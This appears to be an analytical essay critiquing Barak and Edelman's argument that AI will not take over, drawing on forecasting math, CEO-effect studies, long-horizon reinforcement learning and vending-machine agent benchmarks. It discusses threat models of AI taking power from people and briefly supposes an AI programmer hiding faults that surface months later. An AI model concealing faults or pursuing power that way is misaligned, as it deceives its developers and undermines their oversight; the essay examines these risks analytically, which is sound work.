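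Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting doesn't cover influence of this kind. In the same essay, they argue that the important property of an AI is its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and they rely mainly on human control to limit that power. By that standard, even a firm limit on how well an AI could forecast elections would do little to limit how it could affect them.

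## Long-term strategy and the AI chief executive

Company leaders and governments make plans that run for years, much further ahead than most useful forecasts. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this limits the advantage a superhuman AI would have in leading them. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a chess game. Raising a company's market value over a decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently judge the strategy until the company has carried it out.

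The main claim is that forecasting error rises with distance until it reaches the level of a simple baseline, and that a better mind gains little beyond that point. Suppose an ordinary forecaster removes a share e^(−t) of the baseline's error when looking t years ahead, and a better one removes e^(−t/2). One month ahead, the better forecaster leads by only 4 percentage points, because both do well. The lead peaks at 25 points about 17 months ahead and falls to less than one point at ten years, so better reasoning helps most at middle distances.

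### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. In the first, an AI adviser has to explain how each proposal, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share, would improve something people can measure. In the second, the AI may choose a strategy it can't explain briefly, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because it has a reply to every possible response. The board would then have to trust the AI blindly for years.

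They doubt that such elaborate strategies work outside games, because too many events there are unpredictable. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive, and that the company with a human leader would remain competitive.

Chess gives some reason for doubt. Barak and Edelman mention that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer helped. The example shows that a human partner can stop adding anything, though Barak and Edelman could reply that chess has no hidden events or chance.

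### What the argument implies for loss of control

Barak and Edelman use the comparison to question the fear that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity. They argue that this would require powerful AIs with long-term goals, and that these be the only powerful AIs in several key fields. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but dispute the second, because people facing a hostile AI could use short-term AIs of their own to secure software and watch other systems.

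The inference is weaker than the argument about companies. An AI might not need a ten-year plan to do great harm, and Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, which is a short-term skill. Their defence also relies on the short-term AIs staying loyal. They argue that an AI rewarded separately for each task has no reason to fail one task to score better on the next. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict one word at a time, and it doesn't fill the page with a single repeated word to make its later predictions easy.

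That defence works only while developers judge each task separately. If an AI programmer hides faults that are discovered months later, its developers may start rewarding it in training for how things look months after it finishes a task. That could give it longer-term goals.

### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman's main evidence about people comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which used Swedish military enlistment records. Nearly all the men took the enlistment test at 18 or 19. It is scored from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5, and each point is half a standard deviation.

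| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

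Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. But the jobs with longer horizons have lower scores and, in many cases, higher pay. They think the high pay makes it unlikely that companies are all hiring the wrong people.

The same table contains evidence against them. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. If planning for more people over longer periods made intelligence less useful, one might expect the opposite.

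Pay is also a poor guide to which skills matter. A decision that raises profits by 1% is worth a hundred times as much in a company a hundred times larger, so large companies can pay far more for a slightly better leader. From the smallest to the largest companies in the table, pay nearly triples, while scores rise by less than half a standard deviation.

Employers also select leaders for other traits. Psychologists interviewed the recruits with average or better test scores and rated their leadership potential. Dal Bó and colleagues found that academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest leadership ratings, despite their high cognitive scores. On average, mayors scored the same as the heads of medium-sized companies on both measures.

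Suppose success as a chief executive depends equally on ten independent traits, the enlistment test measures one of them, and boards hire the best 1% of people overall. Their hires would score about 0.84 standard deviations above average on the test, almost exactly the Swedish figure for large companies. If a typical hire's score rose to five standard deviations above average and the other nine traits stayed the same, their overall ability would go from a level that about one person in 260 reaches to one that about one in 29,000 reaches. A modest average score among chief executives is therefore compatible with a large benefit from much greater intelligence.

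AI Impacts makes a similar objection, and adds that a chaotic problem doesn't necessarily need less skill, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them may be very hard. Chaos reduces the gain from each extra unit of intelligence, but Barak and Edelman don't show that the gain falls close to zero. In the forecasting example, the better forecaster still leads by 7.5 percentage points five years ahead, which could be worth a great deal to a company making a large investment.

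### How much chief executives affect results

If chief executives hardly affect their companies' results, an AI could do little to improve those results by taking the job. Researchers usually measure chief executives' influence by removing the variation in company profits associated with the year, the industry and the company, then seeing how much of the rest is associated with who was in charge.

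In 2014 Markus Fitza tested this method on data from the 1,500 largest American companies between 1993 and 2012 (Carrier Management, 2015). It attributed 17.7% of the variation in profit to chief executives. Fitza then replaced every profit figure with a random number, so that the true effect was zero, and the method still gave 13.3% on average. After allowing for chance, he concluded that only 3.9% to 5.0% could clearly be credited to chief executives.

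Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the analysis with 20,348 company-years of data on 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 companies. They argued that the false effect came from the method, which gives each executive an adjustable number. Every extra number fits a little of the noise, so about 2,200 extra numbers fitted to 20,348 results should explain about 11% of the variation in pure noise, which is what they found.

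| Method | Effect in real profits | Effect in random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Quigley and Graffin's repeat | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| The repeat, corrected for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The multilevel model estimates how widely executives' effects are spread instead of fitting each one separately, so it finds almost no executive effect in random data. This answers Fitza's original calculation but doesn't account for every kind of luck. His random numbers were independent from year to year, while real luck can last for a whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches when she took over General Motors.

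They reply that luck hides the effect of leadership as often as it imitates it, so it should cancel out over many executives. Luck does cancel out in the average, but the method measures the spread, which luck increases. If skill has a standard deviation of 3 points of profit and lasting luck has a standard deviation of 2, the variance credited to executives is 13, of which 4 is luck. Fitza (2017) argues in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of executives is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) generally confirmed a large effect in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, using another method and a larger sample, but correcting for the number of variables reduced it markedly.

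Chief executives can matter even if they account for only a small share of the variation in profit. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, an executive one standard deviation better than average adds about 3.7 percentage points a year to profit as a share of assets, when the average company earns less than 5%. If executives accounted for only 3.9% of the variation, the gain would still be about 1.6 points. As in poker, differences among the people who now compete do not limit what a much better leader could do.

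Luck makes good leaders hard to recognise. On the same model's figures, an executive who adds 3.7 points a year would need about nine years for the gain to reach two standard errors. This supports Barak and Edelman's doubt that a board would trust an AI blindly. But copies of one AI could run a hundred companies and produce a hundred company-years of evidence in one year, although a shared mistake or a recession would affect them all.

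### Learning from a distant reward

Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to teach. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and developers reward it for good results. If the reward comes only at the end and each step may lead to a dead end, the chance of getting a reward to learn from shrinks exponentially with the length of the task. With a 1% risk of a dead end at each step, about 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000.

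Hilton and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured a different cost of distance. Their AI had to identify a handwritten digit at each step. They varied h, roughly the number of steps over which the training method looked for the results of each action, and counted the attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy. With a large h, the method credits or blames an action for many later results that it didn't cause, which adds noise. Hilton and colleagues showed that the variance of the learning signal is approximately

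A + B(h + 1/h − 2)

where A is the noise in the task itself and B measures the noise from misplaced credit. Because extra attempts average out the noise, the number needed should be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h. The experiment closely matched this, except at short horizons and with the larger networks. So in this task the cost of distance grows in a straight line, not exponentially.

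This doesn't refute Barak and Edelman, because the task had no dead ends. Each digit was independent of the AI's earlier actions, and the AI received a reward at every step. A comment in *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the paper, points out that the result doesn't account for sparse rewards, so real training might need more computing power.

The exponential problem also becomes less severe as the AI becomes more competent. If the risk of a dead end falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, about 37% of attempts survive 1,000 steps, as many as survived 100 before. Developers can therefore start an agent on short tasks and lengthen them as it improves. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) proposes matching the number of steps an agent may take to its current ability, instead of allowing the maximum from the beginning.

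More data alone may not solve the problem. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested methods that learn from records of past behaviour, using up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data. Many stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, and the length of the tasks appeared to be the main cause. Barak and Edelman were right that longer tasks make learning harder, but how much harder depends on the task and the training method.

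### AI agents that run businesses

Since 2025 researchers have tested this more directly by giving language models simulated businesses to run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs one vending machine over about two thousand messages. Some runs went very well, but every model had others that failed, and even the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes failed badly. Typically the agent misread its own situation, for example by believing an order had arrived when it hadn't, and then got stuck on something irrelevant or gave up. The failures usually came well after the model's memory had filled up, so a full memory didn't directly explain them.

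These errors concern the present. An agent can find out whether a delivery has come by checking its stock, without a forecast. Anthropic's model Claude had similar trouble with a real shop, a small one in the company's San Francisco office that it ran for about a month in spring 2025. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Anthropic later reported much better results with newer models and with procedures that made the agent check costs before quoting a price.

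Newer tests are harder and separate the causes of failure better. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that language models play the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so two runs can differ by chance. YC-Bench instead simulates a year at a start-up under fixed rules, so any variation between runs must come from the agent. *AutoVend* (2026) argues that it is hard to tell from final profits why agents fail, and ties its measurements to particular sites and tasks. It also describes a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete, so results depend on opponents as well as chance.

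Running a vending machine doesn't reproduce Barak and Edelman's thought experiment, in which a person with AI tools competes for years against a company run entirely by AI. A vending machine gives quick feedback, and its operator rarely has to make a commitment that lasts a decade. But the AI managers' early failures are poor evidence that unpredictability limits them, because most came from mistakes a careful shopkeeper would avoid.

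### Strategy without a long forecast

A good strategy may not need a detailed forecast. Suppose that launching a product costs £100 million, and that the product is equally likely to bring in £150 million or £30 million. Launching immediately loses £10 million on average. A trial in one city costs £10 million and shows which case is true, so the company can avoid a launch that would lose money. With the trial, the company gains £15 million on average. Perfect foresight would gain £25 million on average, only £10 million more, because it saves the cost of the trial.

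Keeping options open in this way replaces a long forecast with a cheap test and a quick decision. Better reasoning still helps, even without longer forecasts, because a smarter company may design a cheaper trial or think of more products to test. Similarly, the town in Millner and Heyen's model gains most from short forecasts because it can keep adjusting.

The method fails when waiting does too much harm. If a rival would take the whole market during the trial, only a company that could foresee demand would make money. A chip factory also takes years to build and can't easily be converted to another use. Barak and Edelman's argument is strongest for commitments like these, where a company can't run a small test first and the results arrive too late to correct the plan.

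Small, frequent improvements can also add up to a long-term advantage. A company that grows 1% faster each quarter is 49% larger after ten years, even if nobody there can predict more than three months ahead. Barak and Edelman could answer that a human chief executive with good AI advisers would gain the same 1%. That depends on how often the company has to wait for its leader. If an AI-run rival revises its prices and plans every hour, a chief executive who approves each change will fall behind. Dropping the approvals would let the company keep up, but AI would then largely run it.
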